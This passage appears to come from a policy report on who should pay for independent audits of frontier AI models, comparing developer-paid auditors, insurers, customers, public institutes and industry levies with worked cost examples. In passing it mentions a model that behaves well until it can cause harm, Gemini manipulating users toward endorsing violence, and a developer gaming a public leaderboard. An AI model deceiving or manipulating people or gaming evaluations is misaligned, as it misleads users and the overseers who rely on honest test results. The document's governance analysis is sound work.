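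In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate a different kind of conflict, in which an evaluator sells services to the companies it ranks. Six imaginary AI companies compete for customers over 40 monthly rounds. In some runs, language models decide how the companies, investors and regulator behave, while in others fixed rules do.

When the evaluator becomes a business, companies can pay to submit several versions of a model and publish only the best score. They can also pay for early information about how new tests work. Repeated attempts inflate the published score even if the evaluator never falsifies one. If scores vary randomly around a model's true ability in a bell curve, the best of ten attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Meta did something similar before releasing Llama 4, when it privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena,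 a public ranking of AI models.

The simulation's results are very tentative. Dave and colleagues ran this comparison with only two pairs of language-model runs, but used 30 random starting points for the rule-based version. In both language-model pairs, selling submissions widened the gap between published scores and how well the models served their users, but only by about 0.01. The market became less concentrated in the language-model runs and more concentrated in the rule-based ones, but neither effect is statistically established. The simulation can help researchers decide what to study in the real market, but it cannot show whether paid evaluation helps or harms competition.

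### Licensing auditors

Supporters of regulatory markets want developers to keep hiring and paying auditors, but want the government to control which auditors they can hire. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed the idea. As Bova et al. describe it, the government sets targets and licenses private auditors, AI companies have to hire one, and the auditors compete to provide better services. The independent verification organisations in Connecticut's law and the FRONTIER Act are versions of this idea.

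The case for such a market is that governments know too little about advanced AI to write detailed rules or test models themselves, while private auditors can hire specialists and develop new methods. An auditor that is lenient to keep one client also risks losing all the others, because the government can revoke its licence. Auditors with good reputations may also be able to charge more, because their approval persuades more people.

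A government can punish a lenient auditor only if it notices the leniency. To judge whether an auditor missed a danger, officials need to understand the model, the test and the evidence, but they are assumed to lack that expertise.

Gujarat's original scheme shows that the power to punish auditors may not keep them honest when the regulator has little information about their work. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. The regulator could decertify a dishonest auditor and cancel that auditor's reports on other plants. Auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

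Supporters can reply that supervising auditors takes less work than auditing every developer. The Gujarat researchers re-checked only a fifth of readings. If a government repeated one in five AI audits at $500,000 each, it would spend an average of $100,000 per audit across all audits. It would need fewer people than if it audited every developer, but they would still have to be as skilled as the auditors. The UK AI Security Institute and the American CAISI already test frontier models and could plausibly repeat audits. A state government that licensed auditors but had no such institute would probably have to hire outside experts to check their work.

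Revoking a licence also has to be a realistic threat. If only two auditors can test frontier models for deception, revoking one licence would give the other auditor a monopoly and could delay every release that needed an audit. Officials might tolerate poor work to avoid this. Suspending an auditor from one type of test, or paying it less for inaccurate results, would be easier to carry out.

### Keeping the developer's money and removing its choice

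Developers can pay for audits without choosing who performs them. Gujarat adopted this arrangement statewide in 2015. Plants pay a set fee, and software assigns auditors at random so that neither plants nor officials can influence the choice.

The state left out an important part of the experiment. 3ie, which helped fund the research, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that officials were still reading audit reports themselves in 2019 instead of sending engineers to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie thinks the reason may have been a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

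The pollution boards of two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered Gujarat's system but did not adopt it. Neither state had a system of third-party auditors to build on.

Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports how accurate audits in Gujarat have been since 2015. The experiment's results may not carry over, because an auditor whose work isn't re-checked has little reason to take every measurement, even if it no longer needs to please the plant.

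India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since made random assignment a national rule for environmental audits. It can also bar auditors who falsify or conceal data. But it left the level and payment of audit fees to later guidelines, and a separate clause lets auditors take work assigned by the company. Officials will have to stop companies from using that clause to avoid random assignment.

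The table compares four repairs that could be used for AI audits while the developer still pays.

| Repair | What it prevents | What it leaves | Main difficulty in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Shopping, and repeat work as a reward for leniency | Bribes and careless work | Few auditors have the right skills |
| Rotation | Very long relationships with one client | The developer still chooses the next auditor | Each new auditor has to learn the developer's systems |
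| Fixed fee | Price-cutting, and payments that depend on the result | A temptation to do less work for the same money | Audits vary greatly in cost |
| Re-checks | False reports that nobody discovers | Mistakes that both teams make | A second team needs access to the same version of the model |

Rotation is the weakest of these on its own. In the earlier example, an auditor with five more years of work from a client loses $1 million by reporting bad news. If a rule limits it to three years and it has two left, it loses only $400,000. But a reputation for leniency still helps it win new clients. Gujarat's original scheme limited auditors to three consecutive years at a plant, but false reporting was still widespread. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of financial auditors in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

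Changing auditors often is also expensive. Suppose an AI audit costs $500,000 in an auditor's first year, including $200,000 for learning the developer's systems, and $300,000 in each later year. Changing the auditor every year then costs $500,000 a year, while changing every three years costs an average of about $367,000. Extending the period to five years saves only another $27,000 a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year where they need time to learn about a client. An assignment of about three years would give most of the savings, provided the developer could neither end it early nor extend it.

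A fixed fee needs more adjustment for AI audits than for factory audits, because a single fee would overpay for a short test of one model and underpay for a review of a whole company. A regulator could instead set an hourly rate and a minimum number of hours for each type of audit. The developer would still pay, but it could not cut the auditor's hours below that minimum after seeing an unwelcome early result.

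Re-checking an AI audit is harder than re-checking a chimney's smoke, because the developer may change the model within days and two competent teams can honestly disagree about a result. One alternative is to test auditors with planted faults. Duflo and colleagues cite the economist David Rahman, who argued that a supervisor can secretly change what a monitor is supposed to observe and see whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could ask a developer's engineers to prepare a model with a hidden fault and give it to the auditor as part of an ordinary audit. The fault would have to be realistic, since an easy one would make a poor auditor look good.

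Random assignment can work even with very few auditors. If only two organisations can test for deception, each will get about half the work however strict it is, so neither gains future business by pleasing a developer. This only works if the draw ignores past findings and developers can't freely reject auditors, since a developer that can turn down two of three qualified auditors has effectively chosen the third.

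Developers have legitimate reasons to object to some auditors, such as poor security or ties to a competitor. Under its agreement with Transluce, OpenAI can screen every person who takes part. If a regulator ruled on such objections and published the number it accepted, developers could protect their secrets without using security as an excuse to avoid strict auditors.

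## When customers or insurers pay

A developer that hires its own auditor can reward leniency with more work. Customers and insurers have better reasons to want an accurate audit, since a customer may come to depend on a faulty model and an insurer may have to pay for the damage it does.

### Why customers wait for each other

Suppose ten companies use the same model, an audit costs $500,000, and the report would be worth $1 million to each of them. Any of the ten would gain by buying it. But if the report becomes public, each would gain more by letting another company pay, which economists call free riding. If the companies cannot coordinate and all reason in the same way, the chance that nobody buys the audit is

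(c/v)^(n/(n−1))

where c is the cost of the audit, v is its value to each customer, and n is the number of customers. With two customers the chance is 25%, and with ten it is 46%. More customers make the audit more valuable in total but less likely to happen.

Small customers won't buy an audit alone. If an audit costs $500,000 and 1,000 customers would each gain $2,000 from the report, it is worth $2 million to them together, but none of them will pay the full price.

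An auditor could sell the report by subscription, but only if subscribers didn't share it. Rating agencies had this problem when investors paid them. They switched to charging bond issuers in the 1970s, and one suggested reason is that the spread of photocopiers made their reports easier to share. An AI audit would be even harder to protect, because its main conclusion may fit in a sentence.

Some consumer organisations get most of their income from sales to consumers. Consumer Reports in the United States, Which? in Britain and Stiftung Warentest in Germany sell their test results to the public, and their magazines carry no advertisements from producers. Most also receive some outside funding. In 2012, Stiftung Warentest received €3.5 million from the government, on top of sales of €39.5 million. It once ordered test products from manufacturers, but now buys them from shops because it found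 that manufacturers were manipulating the products. An auditor funded by subscribers could likewise buy access to a released AI model as an ordinary customer, but not to unreleased models or internal test results.

A bank or a government department may have enough at stake to commission an audit on its own, but it will count only its own losses. In the worked example, an unsafe release does $100 million of harm, of which the developer bears $30 million. Suppose customers bear $5 million and outsiders the other $65 million. Auditing the novice's model stops an unsafe release 18% of the time, which saves customers $900,000 on average and outsiders $11.7 million. Even if customers pooled their money, they would not pay $1 million for the audit.

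### Certificates bought by sellers and by buyers

Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, found that certification tells buyers more when sellers pay for it, which undercuts one possible reason for having customers pay for audits. In their model, a seller knows whether its product is good but a buyer does not, and an honest certifier can reveal the product's quality for a fee. Sellers use certification to signal that quality, while buyers use it to inspect the product.

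Suppose a reliable AI model is worth $10 million to a customer and costs $5.5 million to build, while an unreliable one is worth $2 million and costs nothing. The customer thinks there is a 40% chance that the model on offer is reliable. The average model is then worth $5.2 million, so nobody would build a reliable one without some way to prove its reliability. The only auditor spends $500,000 on each audit.

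If developers buy the audits, only those with reliable models do so. The customer can therefore infer that a model without an audit is unreliable.

If the customer buys the audit, a developer with an unreliable model can ask a high price and hope that the customer doesn't check. A customer that always checked would deter this, but then it would be wasting money on checks. The result is a mixture, in which some developers bluff and the customer checks some of the time. The auditor earns most when the customer is unsure, so it sets a fee that leaves an even chance that a high-priced model is unreliable. The formulas in the paper give these results:

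| | Developer buys the audit | Customer buys the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's most profitable fee | $4.5 million | $2 million |
| Chance that an audit takes place | 40% | 53% |
| Chance that the customer learns the model's quality before deciding | 100% | 73% |
| Chance that no sale takes place | 0% | 27% |
| Average gain to everyone in the market | $2.8 million | $2.2 million |

Stahl and Strausz found an exception for subsidised audits. In this example, if a subsidy brings the customer's price below $380,000, it is better for the customer to buy. Bluffing becomes rare, and the customer can deter it without auditing every reliable model. But the advantage is small, since even free audits would raise the average gain only to $2.84 million.

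### How well this result fits AI

In their comparison, Stahl and Strausz deliberately assume that auditors tell the truth whoever pays them. They note that a seller with a poor product would like to bribe the certifier whether buyers or sellers pay. They conclude that charging buyers is justified only if corruption is significantly worse when sellers pay.

In the example, certification can still work if the auditor is somewhat lenient. Suppose the auditor charges developers $500,000. If it passes more than two thirds of unreliable models, a certified model is worth less than $6 million to the customer, and developers can no longer recover the cost of building and certifying a reliable one. Auditors in Gujarat's ordinary system were probably more lenient than this, since they seem to have passed nearly nine in ten violations of the limit for airborne particles. The bias in bond ratings was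 much smaller.

A certifier's honesty is easier to trust when faults later come to light. In the car industry, suppliers request the tests on about 80% of parts, but a certifier that passes a bad part will probably be found out when the part fails. A business may similarly discover that a chatbot gives wrong answers, but it is much less likely to discover that a model would help someone make a weapon.

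The model's assumption that all harm falls on the buyer is also its worst fit for frontier AI. When an AI system mainly endangers outsiders, neither arrangement leads to the audit.

A third assumption is that sellers know the quality of what they sell. This is reasonable for an expert developer, whose failure to get an audit may well be a bad sign. A novice may have no audit because it has never thought about the risk, so customers learn less from the lack of one.

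For audits of ordinary reliability, the case for having customers pay instead of developers is weak. Having customers pay would reduce one conflict of interest but result in fewer useful audits, and assigning auditors independently addresses that conflict more directly.

### Compulsory liability insurance

Unlike customers, an insurer that covers harm to outsiders has a financial reason to care about that harm. In July 2026 Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with insurers taking the place of independent verification organisations.

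The insurer would either assess the developer or hire an independent firm to do so. The developer would still pay much of the cost through its premium, but it would no longer choose the evaluator. The insurer could write safety rules into the policy, keep monitoring the developer, and refuse to continue cover until the developer fixed a fault. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company. The developer would be reassessed if it began a new frontier training run or decided to let anyone download a model.

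Weil argues that insurers would want accuracy because they pay the difference in claims if they charge too little and lose the client if they charge too much. In the earlier example, an auditor that reported an unsafe model lost $1 million in future profit, but an insurer that approved the same model to keep the client would take on $100 million of harm.

Insurance also affects developers that cannot pay for the harm they cause, whom lawyers call judgment-proof. If a model could cause $100 million in harm and the company has only $4 million to lose, it has no financial reason to worry about the other $96 million. Suppose the law made the company liable for the full $100 million and required it to carry that much insurance. With a 20% chance that the model is unsafe, the premium would have to be at least $20 million, twice what a safe release earns. If the model passed an audit, the chance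 would fall to 2.7% and the premium to $2.7 million, so the company would have a clear financial reason to buy a $500,000 audit.

The same is true of the overconfident novice, which puts the chance at 2% and sees no point in an audit. The insurer would set the novice's premium using its own estimate. No other arrangement considered so far gives both developers a strong reason to buy an audit.

### Fire laboratories and crash ratings

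Weil relies on two precedents. One is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment that could burn down the buildings they covered. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones a faulty one would hurt, as Stahl and Strausz's result requires.

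The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is the closer parallel for AI. Car insurers fund the institute, which rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians have no say in which cars drivers buy, but nearly every American state requires car owners to carry liability insurance. Insurers therefore pay when pedestrians are hurt, which gives them a reason to want safer cars.

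Car insurers also fund the institute jointly. If one insurer paid for public ratings by itself, its competitors could use them for free, just as customers can with a published audit. AI insurers would probably need a joint body too, especially for research into better tests.

Both precedents come from markets where fires and crashes were frequent enough to learn from. Weil accepts that insurers need more than money at risk to be good verifiers. Cover must also be compulsory, insurers need enough capital to pay claims, and the insured company has to keep some of the risk so that it stays careful.

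### Losses that are too large or too rare

An insurer can also be judgment-proof. Suppose a developer has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But an insurer with $1 billion of capital can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $100,000 a year. The insurer would have little reason to pay for a $500,000 audit of this risk.

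Weil concedes the point, citing an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and says that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. The proposal would therefore also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. Courts could award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that almost happened. Public funds could backstop the largest losses.

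Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses reduce extreme risks, because secure models, strong containment and close monitoring help with both. This holds for the failures behind the attack on Hugging Face, but is less convincing for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to cause extreme harm, or one that helps someone make biological weapons. An insurer could have years of low claims without paying to test for either.

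Insurers also have few past losses from which to estimate AI risk. Weil replies that they covered satellites before there was any loss history, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Insurers need only a price at which they are willing to offer coverage, and they can charge more when they have little evidence.

Insurers could set a price, but they might take a long time to find out whether it was right. Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance a year of causing a $100 million claim. There is a 36% chance of no claims at all in five years. If the true risk were half as large, that chance would be 61%. Five years without a claim would therefore do little to show which estimate was correct, and an insurer that underestimated the risk would win clients in the meantime. Developers could shop for optimistic insurers much as they shop for lenient auditors, although an optimistic insurer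 eventually has to pay the claims it underestimated.

Weil says governments could run this system without expertise in AI, since they would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. That seems too hopeful, because officials cannot choose a sensible minimum, or judge whether an insurer has enough capital, without some idea of how much harm a model could do.

### Why an insurer might not pay for the audit

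Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, gives a reason to doubt that insurers would look closely even at ordinary risks. The paper is about professional firms that use AI, such as radiology groups and translation agencies. Some keep their staff skilled enough to catch the AI's errors. These firms can prove their skill to clients by promising compensation for mistakes, because a skilled firm expects to pay less often. An underwriter, the insurer that sets the policy's terms, covers part of the compensation and can audit the firm's training and staffing records.

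In Bauer's model, the underwriter acting alone never pays for an audit, however cheap it is. Suppose skilled firms average $20,000 a year in claims and careless ones $80,000, the profession has equal numbers of each, and the underwriter adds 25% to expected claims. Without an audit, it charges the rate for the whole profession, $62,500. Only skilled firms offer the promise, because careless ones would have to pay too much of the compensation themselves. The underwriter therefore keeps an average of $42,500 per policy after claims. A perfect audit would show that the firm was skilled, which would lower its premium to $25,000 and leave the underwriter with $5,000 before the cost of the audit.

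If the underwriter instead bases its premium on the firms that make the promise, the audit doesn't change the premium, but it still costs money. In Bauer's main scenario, an underwriter that doesn't audit and charges the rate for the profession pays out 26% of its premiums in claims, compared with 80% for one that audits perfectly.

The firm would gain what the underwriter loses, and clients would also benefit because more firms could prove their skill. Bauer suggests a standard for documenting how carefully an underwriter has checked a firm, so that firms could pay extra for a proper audit. The scenario's numbers are illustrative, and even the audit that is best for all parties combined is very light and identifies the firm's type only 8% of the time.

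This setting differs from frontier AI in several ways. Under Weil's proposal, careless developers would have to buy insurance too. That alone doesn't give the insurer a reason to audit. If both types in the example pay $62,500, the insurer makes an average profit of $12,500 per developer. A perfect audit would lower one premium to $25,000 and raise the other to $100,000, so the average profit before audit costs would stay the same and the insurer would lose whatever it spent on the audit.

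A competing insurer that audits, however, can draw skilled firms away by offering them a premium of $40,000. The first insurer is left with careless firms that each pay $62,500 and cost it $80,000, so it has to start auditing too. Weil's argument therefore depends on competition among several insurers as well as a legal requirement.

Frontier developers are also few enough for an insurer to assess each one individually, and an audit may lead a developer to fix a fault before it causes a claim. Bauer's calculation of the underwriter's profit leaves out the savings from avoided claims. The result probably overstates the problem for frontier AI, but the problem would be serious if only one or two insurers were willing to cover the risk. A law could address this by requiring an audit for every policy.

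### What insurers and certifiers sell now

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is the nearest thing to insurer-backed auditing. AIUC offers certification, auditing and insurance, according to the assurance firm Schellman, which Desai runs. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports that an agent must undergo thousands of simulated attacks and failures based on real incidents to earn a certificate, with new tests at least every three months.

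KPMG had its own AI system certified under AIUC-1 and lists the coding company Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey among other holders. The accounting software company BlackLine joined them in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). These companies mostly sell AI products to other businesses, and the certificate helps them do so. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says AIUC-1 is meant to encourage businesses to adopt AI by addressing concerns such as security, reliability and data privacy. More than 250 security leaders at large American companies help shape the standard, so customers influence the tests without having to buy them individually.

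In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' body, announced a joint certification that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination of how a service company controls its systems and data. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, describes it as a review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the certification is still in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

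Like the early UL, AIUC-1 has an insurer behind it, but that alone doesn't make its tests strict. AIUC accredits the auditors, and it would lose money on a lenient certificate only if it had insured the same company and kept the risk instead of passing it to other insurers. The certificate covers a particular agent and doesn't replace an audit of the frontier model the agent runs on.

Weil notes that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, that underwriters at Lloyd's back policies against chatbot errors, and that some cyber policies now include security failures caused by AI. These policies mostly cover ordinary business losses. According to Bauer, the new AI liability policies have limits in the eight figures, which means less than 100 million for each organisation. General liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. Developers have little reason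 to buy more cover, because it would insure them against harm they could never be made to pay for.

### How premiums would fall on different developers

Weil expects insurers to base premiums on the computing power used to train a model, its evaluation results, and how widely the developer releases it, and to charge more when a model is hard to assess. The table shows the lowest premium that would cover expected claims in the worked example. The example assumes $100 million of cover and a model that has a 20% chance, before any test, of being unsafe.

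| Developer and evidence | Chance that the model is unsafe | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with no test | 20% | $20 million |
| Novice whose model passed an audit | 2.7% | $2.7 million |
| Expert whose model passed an internal test that the insurer cannot check | 20% | $20 million |
| Expert whose model passed an internal test that the insurer trusts | 2.7% | $2.7 million |
| Expert whose model passed an internal test and an independent audit | 0.3% | About $310,000 |

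An expert would therefore pay well for an auditor to confirm its internal test, even if the expert learned nothing new about its own model. Once the insurer trusts that test, a further independent audit is still worth $1.08 million to the expert, the same as under full liability. If the insurer charged everybody the same premium, experts would pay for novices' risks and would have even more reason to prove that their own were lower.

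Small developers would have more trouble. Suppose a novice has a twentieth of the original stakes, so that a safe release earns $500,000 and an unsafe one does $5 million of harm. Its premium after passing an audit would be only $135,000, but the audit itself would cost $500,000, as much as a safe release earns. An insurer would probably have to rely on a questionnaire or a cheap screening test instead.

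If this developer's model could still do $100 million of harm, the premium would be $2.7 million even after the model passed its audit, and the developer could not afford to release it. Weil thinks this is how the system should work. That is right if the insurer's estimate is accurate and the developer's earnings reflect most of the model's benefits. It is less clearly right for a free model that many people would find useful, or for a safe model whose developer cannot afford to document its safety.

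Insurance on the present scale would make little difference to the largest developers. Anthropic, which plans to spend far more than $50 million on outside evaluation, could pay a claim of that size without an insurer. A $100 million insurance minimum would mainly change the behaviour of smaller companies. To affect the largest, the minimum would have to be in the billions, far above the limits on the AI liability policies that Bauer describes.

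## When government, an industry levy or donors pay

In the worked example, most of the benefit of an audit goes to people who never deal with the developer. Auditing the novice's model spares these outsiders an average of $11.7 million in harm. If the harm would fall on a million people, each of them gains $11.70. None of them would pay $500,000 for the audit, and no auditor could bill them all, but a tax of 50 cents each would cover it.

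Economists call something a public good if one person can benefit without leaving less for others and nobody can exclude people who don't pay. Private buyers buy too little of it because each counts only its own share of the benefit. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes an AI test with this kind of benefit. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when a user made it directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on these topics by more than 50 percentage points. The change protects people whom a manipulated user might have attacked, but FAR.AI could not have sold them the test.

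Taxes, a levy on the industry and donations can all pay for audits that no single buyer would fund.

### What public institutes spend and do

In January 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million (about $88 million) in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues. The American CAISI had much less. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier models.

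Governments can share some of the cost. In July 2025, eight countries and the European Commission announced a joint exercise in testing AI agents. A test that one government's institute develops is useful to the others, so each has little reason to pay for its own.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, ask which audits a government should carry out itself. They compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, including those for aircraft, radio equipment, medical software and company accounts. They divide an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies tend to do more of this work when:

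- the auditor needs sensitive information
- checking a company's claims is expensive
- the risks are uncertain
- outsiders could suffer serious harm.

Aviation authorities, for example, are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio equipment security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private auditors, supervised by a public body, could check security and company governance and run tests that need only a model's answers. For example, government scientists might test whether a model has hidden knowledge about nuclear weapons, while a private firm checks who can enter the developer's data centre.

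Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits, as in nuclear safety, though they call this a rough first approximation. The UK institute, which serves a much smaller jurisdiction, had just reached the bottom of that range by early 2026. The US institute had fewer resources than the British one, even though most of the leading developers are in the United States.

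This approach describes how existing systems divide the work but does not measure whether the division keeps people safe. Aviation is an awkward model to copy. Brundage and colleagues recount how the Federal Aviation Administration delegated more and more of its work, until Boeing was certifying 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself. Two of these planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys 39% reported undue pressure from management. Making a public body responsible for audits does little good if it lacks the staff to do them.

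### Pay and political pressure

Those staff are hard to hire because governments compete with AI companies for them. If a company pays a researcher $600,000 a year and a public institute pays $150,000, matching the company's pay for 100 researchers would cost an extra $45 million a year, about half of the UK institute's funding. An institute can attract some people with interesting work and a chance to serve the public, but it will probably lose many of them once they have the experience companies want.

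This is one reason Brundage and colleagues prefer a market of private auditors with public oversight. Stein and colleagues also want a mixture of public and private auditors, and the two groups differ mainly on who should run the most sensitive tests. Because governments already employ people who are allowed to know how nuclear and biological weapons work, they have an advantage in testing for those risks, but not in testing whether a model is deceptive.

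A public auditor depends on politicians for its budget rather than on the developer for a fee. Curi reports that the White House favours letting the AI industry police itself. One official there said that companies have the most expertise and that "These people are not 12-year-olds." A public auditor under such a government might hesitate to publish a report that called for delaying a popular model.

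The UK has a milder version of this conflict. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) presents outside checks of AI as a way to increase adoption and economic growth. It values the country's AI assurance market at about £1 billion in 2024 and projects more than £18.8 billion by 2035. A ministry that has promised growth has a reason to prefer reassuring results, although adoption and safety are compatible goals if checks lead customers to trust AI that deserves it.

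Parliaments could reduce the pressure by fixing an institute's budget for several years and requiring it to publish its findings. Publication can also help the taxpayers who fund the assessments decide which developer to trust, though even a secret report can help a developer fix a fault. Brundage and colleagues note that governments rarely publish much about their assessments, although the UK institute shares more than most.

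### Paying for methods instead of audits

Governments can also pay to improve auditing without funding any audits. In its roadmap, the UK government promised £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund to support new ways to identify and address risks from highly capable AI systems. The first round of applications was due in spring 2026. The same money would pay for about 29 audits at $500,000 each.

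Research into audit methods is arguably the better use of the fund. An audit covers one model and may be out of date within weeks, while every auditor can use a published method for years. Private auditors have little reason to pay for research that their competitors can copy, so public money is easier to justify for this research than for most individual audits. But a new method doesn't improve safety until someone pays to use it, and the fund doesn't solve that problem.

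The UK government also found obstacles other than money. Auditors told it they struggle to hire people with the full range of skills, which can include machine learning, law and governance. Developers may refuse to share information because they want to protect trade secrets or don't understand the risks of their own systems. The government considered certifying auditing methods and accrediting auditing firms, but thought the market was too immature for either. It chose to start by building a profession, with a voluntary code of ethics and an agreed list of skills.

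This is sensible as a long-term plan, although a voluntary code won't stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor.

In the EU, donors have been paying for part of a public body's work. Founders Pledge says that the AI Office has a mandate to enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity. Founders Pledge therefore gave FAR.AI $500,000 to develop tests of manipulation for a consortium that works for the AI Office, and another nonprofit, Apart Research, $200,000 for similar work. The grants may add capacity quickly, but a regulator that relies on charity to enforce a law could lose the ability to do so when a donor changes its priorities.

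### A pooled fund

A levy would make the industry, rather than taxpayers, pay for audits. This seems fairer, since the industry earns the revenue and creates the risk.

Companies have paid for inspections together before. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It was the start of TÜV, whose organisations now inspect cars and medical devices. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue that AI developers should do something similar before a disaster forces them to.

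Under their plan, each of the leading companies would pay a small share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, into an AI Assessment Fund. A company spending $19 billion would pay about $10 million, and one spending $100 billion would pay $50 million. If five companies paid an average of $30 million, the fund would have $150 million a year, enough for 300 audits at $500,000 or 15 investigations at $10 million.

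The fund would choose and pay the auditors, so companies would not choose or directly pay their own, as with the central pool in the Gujarat experiment. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This would also reduce the risk of breaking antitrust law, since competitors would not be making decisions together. The fund would set minimum requirements for auditors, rotate them after a set period, give them a protected way to report interference, and punish companies that retaliated.

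The plan has two problems. The first is that the Frontier Model Forum would start the fund with its founding members, and nobody would have to join. Suppose there are six developers, and each dollar in the fund gives them $3 of benefit in total by preventing accidents that damage the whole industry's reputation. A developer that contributes a dollar gets back only 50 cents from it, but if all six contribute a dollar, each gets back $3. Each still does best by contributing nothing while the others pay, which is the usual argument for making a levy compulsory.

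The other problem is basing payments on capital spending. A company that owned its data centres would pay a great deal, while one that rented all its computing might pay almost nothing, even if its models were just as dangerous. Basing the charge on total spending to develop AI, including rent, would treat them alike.

Besides payment by insurers and business customers, Brundage and colleagues consider funds run by a regulator, levies run by an industry body or an independent organisation, and mixtures of these. They think even a small levy could greatly expand auditing. They don't yet recommend any of these options, because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work, and they call for research instead.

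That caution is reasonable, but delay also has a drawback, because developers will continue to choose and often pay their own evaluators while researchers look for the ideal arrangement. A government could start with a small levy and change it as evidence comes in.

### How America pays to check its financial auditors

American financial auditing has a compulsory levy that has worked for more than 20 years. It funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the accounting firms that audit companies on American stock markets. Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor turned out to have approved misleading accounts. The PCAOB's budget for 2025 was about $400 million.

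Most of the money comes from an "accounting support fee" that works as follows:

- The PCAOB draws up a budget each year, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, has to approve it.
- Listed companies share most of the cost in proportion to their market value. Those worth less than $75 million pay nothing. Brokers and dealers in securities pay a smaller part.
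- An accounting firm may not give a company's accounts a clean opinion while the company owes an overdue fee.
- Fines pay for accounting students' scholarships, so the PCAOB does not gain by punishing more firms.

The burden on each company is tiny. If listed companies are worth $60 trillion in total and have to raise $350 million, a company worth $1 billion pays about $5,800.

The fee pays only for oversight, and listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The closest equivalent in AI would be a levy to fund repeat checks of developers' audits. In the earlier example, repeating one audit in five costs an average of $100,000 across all audits, so a levy covering 100 audits a year would have to raise $10 million. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

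Stable funding hasn't made the PCAOB's work easy. Brundage and colleagues note that its inspections have repeatedly found auditors who paid too little attention to detail or treated the work as a checklist. Former PCAOB employees who had joined the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's case. An AI oversight body would face a similar danger, because the auditors it inspects would want to hire its staff.

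A levy does not protect an organisation from politics either. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC, but the final law left out that provision.

### Dividing the bill

Suppose an AI levy has to raise $10 million a year from five developers with combined revenue of $10 billion. It could charge each developer 0.1% of revenue or a flat fee of $2 million.

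| Annual revenue | Levy of 0.1% of revenue | Equal fee | Equal fee as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | $8 million | $2 million | 0.025% |
| $1.5 billion | $1.5 million | $2 million | 0.13% |
| $400 million | $400,000 | $2 million | 0.5% |
| $90 million | $90,000 | $2 million | 2.2% |
| $10 million | $10,000 | $2 million | 20% |

The equal fee would probably drive the smallest developer out of the market, while the proportional levy would cost it less than one employee's salary. The proportional levy would also have little effect on prices. In the earlier example, where a developer charges $60 a year for a subscription, a 0.1% levy raises the most profitable price by about one cent.

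But a proportional levy makes the fund depend on one company, since the largest developer in the table pays 80% of the total. If the fund is voluntary, that developer can threaten to leave after an unwelcome report. A compulsory levy removes the threat, although the developer will still have the most reason to lobby against the fund. Legislators could limit any company's share to, say, 40%, but the smaller developers would then have to pay three times as much or the fund would have to shrink.

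A levy could charge developers a share of their revenue or of their spending on AI development, whichever is higher, so that those that spend heavily but sell little also contribute.

### Whether experts should subsidise novices

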